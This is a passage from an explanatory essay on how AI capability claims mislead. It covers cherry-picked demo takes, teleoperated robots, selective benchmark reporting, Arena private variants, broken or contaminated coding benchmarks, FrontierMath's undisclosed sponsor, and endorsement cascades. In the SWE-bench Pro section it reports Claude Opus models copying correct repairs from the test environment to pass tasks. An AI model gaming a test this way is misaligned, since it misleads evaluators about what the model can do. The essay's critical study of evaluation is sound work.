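A careful outsider could have learned something about the failed takes within months, because California requires companies to report how often drivers take over from self-driving test cars. Harris (2017), in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, found that Tesla reported 182 takeovers in 550 miles for 2016. Nearly all came from four cars over one long weekend in October, possibly during the filming. According to an account published by Consumer Watchdog, 96% of the miles were driven over three rainy days,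 mainly for filming.

That is about one takeover every three miles. If the route was ten miles long and takeovers came at random, about one run in 27 would have none. The 550 miles would allow 55 runs, giving about an 87% chance of at least one run without a takeover. This is only a rough illustration, since some drivers may have taken over needlessly and some of the miles may not have been on the filmed route. But it shows how a company could film a flawless drive with a car that usually needed a driver to take over every few miles.

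The same calculation works for any demonstration. If a system has a success rate of *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that works 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of producing at least one good take in 50 attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

| Success rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
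| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a robot succeeds 90% of the time and a 70% chance that it succeeds 5% of the time. If the company announces a single attempt in advance and the robot succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18, and her belief that the robot is the reliable kind rises to about 89%. If the company films 50 attempts and shows her the best, the footage could be identical, but the ratio is barely above 1 and her belief should rise only to about 32%.

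Tesla has since achieved part of what the video depicted. In September 2026 it announced that its robotaxis had driven over a million miles without a safety monitor in the car (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By November the service covered seven cities, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*). For cars that customers own, Tesla was still promising unsupervised driving for the following year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Ten-year delays are common in this field, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Understanding AI, wrote in 2024 that new technology rarely gets from a laboratory demonstration into a working robot in less time than that.

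### Hidden operators

A live demonstration can mislead even though it rules out editing and retakes. In October 2024, Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests at a party in Burbank, California. Musk told the crowd, accurately, that this was "not a canned video". But people familiar with the event told Bloomberg that employees elsewhere were controlling some of what the robots did (the story ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event*, 2024). The robots did walk on their own, using AI.

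One robot bartender apparently told a guest that it was being "assisted by a human", but Musk didn't mention this in his webcast remarks. Gene Munster, a professional investor who attended, later said he had been "fooled". Another guest, the analyst Dan Ives, wrote that the robot might be much closer to reality than people had thought.

A demonstration run by remote control, or teleoperation, still tests the robot's body, even though a person supplies the intelligence. The MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" under human control. The party was therefore fair evidence that Optimus's hands could serve a drink, but almost no evidence that its software could direct them to do it.

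Later displays left it unclear whether people were controlling Tesla's Optimus robots. Musk said that nobody was controlling an Optimus that performed kung fu at a film premiere in October 2025. Two months later, another Optimus that was handing out water bottles at a Tesla event in Miami knocked some over, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Some viewers thought it had copied an operator pulling off a headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, couldn't establish what had happened or whether the robots still relied on people. Musk may well have been right about the kung fu even if someone was controlling the robot in Miami, because handing out bottles is harder for software.

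### Flattering tasks

The startup Cognition launched its coding agent Devin in March 2024. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, said it carries out engineering tasks that require thousands of decisions. In a second video, the company presented Devin as earning money on Upwork, a site where freelancers find jobs. *Devin AI*, on the site prog.world, points out that the footage shows someone searching for the job, and infers that Cognition picked one to suit Devin.

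The programmer Carl Brown went through the video in detail and concluded that Devin hadn't done the job the client advertised. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* reports that Brown found errors Devin had generated in its own code. Fixing such errors looks like productive work to viewers who don't know Devin made them. Brown still thought the result "kind of impressive", according to Futurism's *Blame Devin*, but called it a lie to say that the video showed Devin getting paid for work.

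Outside researchers later gave Devin 20 tasks of their own, and it completed three, according to ITPro. With so few tasks, the true success rate on similar work could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Even the top of that range is far below what the launch led people to expect. But Devin was an early product, and the OpenAI agents of 2026 described earlier could finish some research tasks that would take a skilled person days, so its score is not a sound basis for judging today's coding agents.

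### Robot videos in 2026

Robots have become much more athletic. At China's televised Spring Festival Gala in 2025, humanoids made by Unitree walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs. A year later they did backflips. At a robot sports competition in Beijing in 2026, one robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, while the fastest the year before took more than 20. These are real gains in balance and speed, but they are weak evidence of how well a robot would pack boxes.

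Dipam Patel, a doctoral researcher at Purdue University, suggested to Ars Technica what a viewer should ask about a robot video:

- Is a person controlling the robot? Patel would assume so unless the company or a research paper explicitly states that it is fully autonomous.
- Has the robot worked in this setting before? Success in an unfamiliar room is much more impressive than a task repeated where the robot learned it.
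- How fast is the playback? Companies often speed up their videos, because robots tend to be slow.

The list should also include the number of takes, for the reasons in the table above, and the amount of practice. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. Sergey Levine, one of its founders, told Ars Technica that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass is a lot harder than doing a backflip in one stage show.

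Some dull videos are impressive when judged by these questions. Gizmodo defended one in which robots very slowly put a bottle of oil and a packet of cocoa in a paper bag, because one robot had relayed a person's spoken request to the others. In March 2026 several roboticists told Understanding AI that the best demonstration at an Nvidia conference was a pair of robotic arms taking a phone out of its box and putting it back. They were impressed because the company, Generalist, said it had prepared in a few days and hadn't trained the robot in the exhibition hall. In the past, a change in the lighting could make a robot fail.

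### When a demonstration is strong evidence

A genuine success proves that a system can do the task at least once, under the conditions of the demonstration. Sometimes that is all anyone needs to know. A hacking agent that steals a bank's data on its fortieth attempt has done the harm despite the earlier failures. Failed attempts also matter less when outsiders can check the output, as with a mathematical proof, but they matter a great deal for a robot meant to look after a child.

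A demonstration can support a broader claim if outsiders choose the tasks. If visitors name five jobs on the spot and watch the robot try each one once, a robot that succeeds half the time will complete all five in only 3% of such sessions, compared with 59% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. But if the company holds 50 sessions in private and publishes the best, the weaker robot has about an 80% chance of completing all five jobs in at least one of them.

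The roboticist Benjie Holson tried something similar in September 2025, when he published 15 household tasks meant to be too hard for the robots of the day, such as peeling an orange and making a peanut butter sandwich. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within three and a half months. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots without a sense of touch could do. In this case, demonstrations corrected an underestimate by an expert who had no product to sell.

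Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in only 52% of attempts, however, and on nearly every task they took four to ten times as long as a person. The company also knew the tasks in advance and trained its robots on them, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would perform on unfamiliar tasks. Longer and more realistic jobs would be a stricter test. In January 2026, Holson published a harder set of tasks, including making a bed and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI reported that it knew of no company that had announced a solution to any of them, but a company that had tried and failed would have had little reason to announce it.

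## What does a benchmark score show?

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks the model got right, so it reflects the failures that a demonstration can leave out. MMLU, for years the standard test of general knowledge, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 academic subjects. SWE-bench, a programming test, gives the model a real bug report from an open-source program. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests then check whether the program works.

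Even an honestly reported score is an estimate. If the tasks were a random sample of some kind of work, a score of *p* on *n* tasks would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that scores 80%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points on 16,000 tasks, 1.8 on 500 and 5.8 on 48. The developer's choices can change a score by much more than this.

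### What the developer chooses

A developer decides which version of its model to test, how to word the prompt, which tools the model may use and how much computation it may use on each question. It also decides how to count repeated attempts. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. If the developer lets it try five times and accepts an answer given at least three times, the chance of success rises to 68%. If one correct attempt out of five is enough, the chance rises to 99%.

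A customer can get the 68% by paying for five attempts and taking the majority answer, but she can get the 99% only if she can tell which attempt is right. Voting can also lower accuracy. If the model gets a question right only 40% of the time, a majority of five attempts has a 32% chance of being right.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run, but not the same six, so it solved eight (17%) at least once across the two runs.

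The rival's settings matter as much as the developer's own. Chan's July 2024 article, *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, examines the launch of Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic compared with scores that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which both were tested. A footnote in Anthropic's report did mention that Microsoft researchers had found higher scores for GPT-4. Chan, who had used all these models, still thought Claude 3 slightly better, so Anthropic's claim was probably true despite the unequal comparison.

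When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it compared MMLU scores obtained under different conditions. It reported 88.7% for GPT-4o, which it had prompted to reason step by step, beside scores for rivals tested without that prompting. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. A caption disclosed the prompting used for GPT-4o but not that the other models were tested without it.

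At the same launch, OpenAI reported only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Opus on the other four, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell. Benchmark scores chosen this way are filtered evidence. If two equally good models are tested on ten benchmarks, each will score higher on about five, and each developer can truthfully report only the ones its model won.

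A reporting choice can also make a model look weaker. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon, it split the task into five parts and found no statistically significant effect. Chan objects that OpenAI made its threshold for significance five times stricter, as if it were testing five unrelated hypotheses, although the parts belonged to one task. Chan argues that the effect is significant when the parts are added together. OpenAI's correction reasonably guards against false alarms, but in a safety test, missing a danger can do more harm than raising a false alarm.

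Models are still tested with unequal set-ups. In September 2026, the opening of OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test, without mentioning that the model had used a custom adapter. Buntz (2026), in *Research & Development World*, reported that Astra came close to a perfect score only with this adapter. It scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and works the same way for every developer's model. The higher score is useful for judging what Astra can do with good elicitation, but the 62.7% is the right figure for comparing it with a rival, unless the rival also had a custom adapter.

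In another respect the launch improved on the old habits, because OpenAI included two results that a company wanting only to impress would have left out. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into vulnerable software, but OpenAI acknowledged that the model's exposure to past software flaws might have affected such results. OpenAI built a new version of the test from more recent flaws, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the score dropped to 39%. The newer flaws may also have been harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much Astra had remembered. OpenAI's tables also placed Astra last on the exam-style benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

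### The best of 27 variants

Selection is harder to spot when a developer tests many models and publishes the score of only one. Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, lets visitors type a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings on a scale also used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 17 points above, about 52%.

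*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws on records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The public records omit private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,864 contests from the site between January and March 2025, asking the unnamed models who had made them. They found 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. The site let developers see how each variant scored and publish only the best result. Some models may have misidentified themselves, and Meta was probably testing more than usual before a launch.

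A developer gains from this even if its variants are all equally good. Let *N* variants have the same true rating, and let each measured rating differ from it by an independent, normally distributed error with standard error *σ*. Write Φ(*z*) for the probability that one variant's error is below *z* standard errors. The highest error is below *z* only if all *N* errors are, which has probability Φ(*z*)ᴺ. Averaging over that distribution gives

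expected error of the highest rating = *σ* × ∫ *z* d[Φ(*z*)ᴺ]

The expected error in a single variant's score is zero, because overestimates and underestimates balance. The highest score among 27 equally good variants will be about two standard errors too high on average (1.998, according to a table from the University of Washington). A single variant has only a 2% chance of being overestimated by that much, but there is a 46% chance that at least one of 27 will be.

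The next table converts this into rating points for two sizes of standard error, using further values from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an article on gwern.net.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 11 points | Excess if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
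| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

To test the simplest case on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling the operator. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two variants of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disagreed with much of the paper. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it said that it had published its policy on private testing in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. It also rejected the paper's simulated gains. Those figures do need care, because the paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena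 estimated that a developer gains about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

LMArena is right that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise. Their margins of error imply a standard error of about 11 points each, and two equal models would then differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer benefits from noise when it can keep the higher score. The two sides' numbers are also more compatible than their tone suggests. A gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5, as in the last column of the table. Quadrupling the votes halves the standard error, so the size of the problem depends largely on how many votes each variant has received.

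New votes reduce the error further. If a variant's score starts 22 points too high by luck and the variant then collects as many new votes as it already had, its expected error falls to 11 points. With nine times as many new votes, it falls to about 2. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending LMArena, adds that variants often differ in quality and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. This is a good answer if the developer releases the winning model.

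Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard in April 2025, but people who tried it were puzzled that it wasn't better. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version on the leaderboard was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one users had. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the team had "fudged" the results "a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks (Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*). More votes for that version would not have corrected the error, because they measured a model that customers couldn't get.

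Private testing also gives developers a supply of real users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. When the researchers trained a model with increasing amounts of Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. That objection seems fair, though ArenaHard's rankings closely match Arena's.

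Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges, and LMArena was defending its own product. The rules have since changed. Under the April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model that took part anonymously keeps a "preliminary" score until it receives enough votes after its release. A developer that offers early access through the site must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. But developers can still test several variants privately, and the site doesn't publish the losing scores, though publishing them was the change that Singh and colleagues most wanted.

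### Faulty tests and remembered answers

A benchmark can also mislead even when the developer reports every result honestly. Some tests mark correct answers as wrong, which understates what a model can do. Contamination, where a benchmark's tasks or answers appear in a model's training data, makes the model look more capable than it is. Programming benchmarks have had serious problems with both.

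SWE-bench's tasks come from the public history of 12 open-source projects. In each task, the model gets the code as it was before programmers fixed a fault, and its repair must pass the programmers' own tests. Some of those tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this smaller set became a standard figure in product launches.

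OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) advised developers to stop reporting scores on that benchmark. OpenAI had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. A model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it had given the function another name. Other tests checked for fixes that weren't in the task description.

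The 59.4% applies only to tasks OpenAI picked because its model had trouble with them, where one would expect to find bad tests. But the 82 tasks with bad tests are 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models had seen some of the benchmark's answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to later versions of the software that had such a setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, for up to 15 turns per task, to find out what they remembered. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce either the original repair or exact details of the task.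 Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from the task's identification number alone. These results don't show what share of the models' scores came from memory.

The two errors can partly offset each other. A model that can repair 90% of such faults would fail the 82 unfair tasks and pass 90% of the other 418, for a score of about 75%. If it had also memorized the required details for 31 of the unfair tasks, it would score about 81%. That is still below its true 90%, but six points above an equally skilled model that had memorized none of those details.

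Code that passes the tests may also not be good enough for a project to accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed AI repairs that had passed the automatic tests, along with the original human repairs for comparison. They would have rejected many of the AI repairs. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every repair that failed the tests, which it thought fairly reasonable. OpenAI's audit gives some reason to doubt that assumption for the hardest tasks, where a good repair could fail the tests.

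OpenAI had an interest in retiring this benchmark, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history, as METR mentions. But readers don't have to trust OpenAI, because the tasks are public and anyone can check whether a task's description mentions the function that its tests require.

### The replacement had the same faults

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 longer tasks. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and several groups soon criticized the benchmark.

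In May 2026 the startup Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 randomly chosen tasks and had an AI judge reassess the results. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that the automatic tests were wrong about a third of the time, rejecting correct solutions in 24% of cases and accepting wrong ones in 8.5%. These are presumably shares of all the trials, since they add up to about a third. If so, the faulty tests lowered the overall score by about 15 points. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an extreme case in which the number 3 is missing from a list and the test requires the program to report that it is not missing.

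Datacurve also found models copying answers from the test environment, which contained the project's full history, including the correct repair. Two Claude Opus models each looked up the answer in more than 12% of their reviewed trials, and copied answers made up 18% of one model's passes and 25% of the other's. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this. Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark, used an AI judge, and had a modest sample. But copied solutions also led Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, to drop SWE-bench Pro from its rankings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

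OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July, less than five months after making it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same week. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty. Faults that the filter missed would raise that figure.

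Some of the tests were too strict and others too lenient. The human reviewers found that for 9.4% of the tasks, the main problem was a test that an incomplete repair could pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. The best model had scored 80.3%, so at least ten points of its score must have come from broken tasks, whether through lenient tests, copied answers or lucky guesses about what the tests required.

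### FrontierMath and the undisclosed sponsor

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret protects against contamination only if developers can't see them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished problems on which the best previous score was 2.0%. The research organisation Epoch AI had built the test with the help of more than 60 mathematicians, and the public learned on the day of the announcement that OpenAI had paid for it.

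Fortune (2025) reported that a contractor for Epoch AI then complained online that the mathematicians hadn't known about the connection to OpenAI. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most contributors had believed only Epoch AI would use their work. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI admitted that even the December announcement had left out who owned the problems and who could see them, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part.

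OpenAI had access to a large share of FrontierMath's problems and solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that a separate set of problems OpenAI hadn't seen would let Epoch AI check the results. This reassured people more than it should have. In *bruce's Shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, bruce warned readers not to infer that the separate set already existed, and linked to a statement by Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer that it didn't yet. bruce also noted that some FrontierMath problems were at school olympiad level, so a score of 25% didn't necessarily mean that o3 could do research mathematics.

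In January 2025, outsiders had to trust OpenAI's word that it had not trained on the problems. None of this proves that it had, but they should have treated the 25% as weaker evidence than a score on problems OpenAI had never seen.

Better evidence came later, though it concerns a different model, GPT-5 Pro, and can't settle what happened with o3. On Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 OpenAI could see (11%). With such small numbers the difference may be chance, but training on the answers should have made the model do better on the problems OpenAI could see.

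In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a revised Tier 4. If Epoch AI kept back a similar share of the revised problems, a model that had only memorised the problems OpenAI could see would have scored about 58%. Astra's score is therefore strong evidence of mathematical ability, despite the benchmark's history. Tier 4 is now almost useless for measuring improvement in the next model, because that model can beat Astra by at most two points.

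### Do benchmarks mainly serve commerce and politics?

Branford and Kraft think developers keep overselling benchmark results for economic and political reasons. They call benchmarks "a tool of power", arguing that high scores bring prestige and trust to well-funded laboratories and make AI look too mysterious for outsiders to question. They cite Llama 4 and FrontierMath as warning signs. They also assume most researchers want better benchmarks for honest reasons, so they criticize incentives more than individual dishonesty.

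A review of 445 benchmarks for language models found that more than half rested on a disputed definition of the ability in question or on no definition. Nearly half offered no argument or evidence that the test measured that ability. A developer that describes a score on such a test as "reasoning" is making a further claim that the score doesn't support. As a practical example, METR found that some software repairs pass the tests but wouldn't satisfy a maintainer.

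The argument from motive is weaker. Branford and Kraft say that the FrontierMath deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", but GPT-5 Pro's results on problems that OpenAI couldn't see were informative whatever OpenAI hoped to gain by paying for the test. Their claim that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and shut people out is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's two audits. OpenAI used those benchmarks for its own safety decisions as well as for marketing, so it had a reason to want them to be accurate.

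Benchmarks are most useful for comparing models over time, if the tasks and settings stay the same and someone other than the developer runs the test. Chan advises ignoring differences of less than a point and taking large gaps seriously. No reporting choice described here could plausibly explain a rise from 13% to 98% on Tier 4, even allowing for the revision. Independent comparisons can also show that a launch claim is exaggerated. OpenAI introduced Astra as the world's most intelligent model, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index, at about 40% of the cost per task.

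A fixed test becomes less useful as models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses the formula φ(*θ* − *c*)(1 − *z*) to describe how much a question helps to distinguish the best models. *θ* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the leading models, and φ is largest when the two are equal. *z* runs from 0 to 1 and represents how familiar models or developers have become with the question. A question can't separate the leading models if they all answer it correctly or all fail it. As models get better, only the hardest questions still help, and those are the most expensive to write.

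Esposito and Zhang also argue that private companies will spend too little on good tests, because everyone benefits from a trustworthy benchmark while its maker collects only part of the value. Their data on the scarcity of expert question-writers come from micro1, a platform for such experts, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on the data, and it would predict errors like those in SWE-bench Pro.

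New questions avoid contamination, but scores on them can't be compared directly with scores on older tests. Testers can still compare new models with older ones by running both on the new test. Datacurve did this with its own benchmark, DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks that need about five times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.5 clearly did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, scoring 70% to the older model's 56%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that had scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro, solved none of the tasks. Datacurve made every model edit files through the same basic tool instead of the one its developer had trained it to use, so some of them could probably have done better.

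## How do endorsements and retelling strengthen a claim?

Most people hear about AI capabilities from a famous mathematician's praise or from the same claim repeated five times in a morning, and never see a table of benchmark scores. The psychologist Robert Cialdini described both kinds of persuasion in *Influence* (1984). Authority is the weight people give an expert's opinion. Social proof is their habit of following what others do or believe, especially when they are unsure themselves. Cialdini argues that people with too much to think about rely on these shortcuts because the shortcuts usually work. A minister who can't judge a proof is right to care what mathematicians think of it, but she makes a mistake if she relies on mathematicians who haven't read it, or on many people who are all repeating one person.

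*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of experiments, found that credible sources are generally more persuasive, though in some conditions high credibility works against a speaker. The advantage may not last. In *The influence of source credibility on communication effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss found that people at first discounted material from sources they distrusted. *Persuasion and Attitude Change* notes that some of them read an article about nuclear submarines that they believed came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Four weeks later, the source's credibility no longer mattered, according to Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*. Hovland and Weiss thought that people had remembered the content but stopped connecting it with the source. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this "sleeper effect", so it justifies little more than recording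 where a claim came from.

A claim is also more persuasive when it comes from more messengers. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* gives the example of tobacco: people are more likely to accept that it is harmful if they hear it from family, friends, government and scientists. But the family and friends probably learned it from the scientists.

### What an endorsement adds

An endorsement is evidence only if the endorser would have been less likely to give it to a worse product. That depends first on what the endorser tested. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, tried GPT-5 on his own unfinished research for *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of reports by OpenAI researchers and outside scientists. One answer saved him between one and three hours, and the model refuted several of his ideas in seconds. When he offered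 vaguer ideas, it responded that they worked and supplied details that did not hold up under scrutiny. He concluded that such models were "just beginning to be useful as research collaborators" and were not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem.

That verdict is worth more than a line of praise, because Gowers chose the problems and reported the failures. It also showed that he was willing to publish a lukewarm opinion of OpenAI's work, which adds weight to the praise he wrote six months later for an OpenAI model's disproof of one of Paul Erdős's conjectures. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that he would have recommended such a paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

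Even an honest expert vouches only for what she checked. In a Google DeepMind project on Erdős's problems, the number of apparently new AI solutions fell from nine to four as experts looked further. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that every reduction came from questions about the existing literature, none from a mathematical error. A mathematician who had confirmed only that the nine proofs were correct would have been right, but her endorsement wouldn't have shown that they were new.

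An endorsement is weaker evidence when the developer chose whom to quote, because it can recruit many reviewers and quote a few, just as it can film many attempts and show the best. Suppose a reviewer with early access praises a good agent 80% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time. Her praise then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the developer gave access to ten such reviewers, working independently, and quotes one who liked the agent, the ratio falls to 1.1, even though she was honest.

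Payment can change the verdict itself. If a fee or the hope of early access to the next model leads the reviewer to praise a good agent 90% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time, her ratio drops from 4 to 1.8. A job can create a similar interest. Jacob Tsimerman was one of nine mathematicians who commented on the disproof in a paper OpenAI released with it in May 2026. In July he announced that he was joining the company. Nothing suggests that this affected his opinion, and other specialists can check the proof. The job would matter much more if he had vouched for something that only OpenAI could see.

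Some reviewers need the developer's permission to publish, so a reader who sees only favourable reviews should ask who else had access. A reviewer who tested the product and published nothing may have disliked it. OpenAI's collection is reassuring on this point because it includes Gowers's complaints and a chapter subtitled "a cautionary tale". The same questions apply to the partner companies that reported on Anthropic's Mythos model.

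### Ten witnesses or one

Suppose a developer sends ten professors the same packet of results. Because the developer chose what went into it, the packet looks impressive with probability 0.9 if the agent can do the job and 0.5 if it can't. Each professor praises an impressive packet 90% of the time and an unimpressive one 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio for one professor's praise is

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.82 ÷ 0.5 = 1.64

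If the professors had each run a separate test that was just as informative, the minister could multiply the ratios, and ten favourable verdicts would give 1.64¹⁰, or about 141. But ten professors who read the same packet can do no more than convince her that the packet is impressive, which has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. No number of further readers can take her past that. If nine of them simply repeat the first one's opinion, the ratio stays at 1.64. Starting from 30%, her belief should be:

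| Professors who praise the agent | Each ran a separate test | All read the same packet | One read it and the rest copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| 5 | 84% | 44% | 41% |
| 10 | 98% | 44% | 41% |

If an eleventh professor ran her own test and liked the result, the minister's confidence in the claim would rise from 44% to 56%, much more than it rose between the first reader of the packet and the tenth.

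Experts who test a claim separately can still share an assumption, so their conclusions aren't necessarily independent. Mathematicians had generally believed the Erdős conjecture that OpenAI's model disproved. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* reports that some have suggested Erdős's authority sent people in the wrong direction.

Experts' verdicts can also stop adding information even when no one copies blindly. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how in a 1992 paper on informational cascades. In a simple version of their model, an agent is equally likely to work or not, and experts announce their verdicts one after another. Each expert has privately run a test that is right 70% of the time, and knows the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them.

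Suppose the first expert announces a good test result and endorses the agent, and the second expert endorses it too. Even if the third expert's test goes badly, two good results against one bad one still favour the agent, so she endorses it as well. The fourth knows that she would have done so whatever her test showed, so he learns nothing from her endorsement. He faces the same choice and makes the same decision, as does everyone after him, which means that a thousand endorsements can rest on two tests.

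If experts go by their own tests when their evidence is evenly balanced, the line will settle on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, however long it is. If 101 experts instead published their test results and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in 10,000. Everyone in the model reasons correctly, and information is lost only because people pass on their conclusions without the evidence. Because so little evidence supports the consensus in a cascade, one good piece of public evidence can overturn it.

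### Ten "unsolved" problems

In October 2025 several OpenAI employees repeated a result about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems, and the result lost its qualifications as it was retold. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems scattered across papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. "Open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a published solution.

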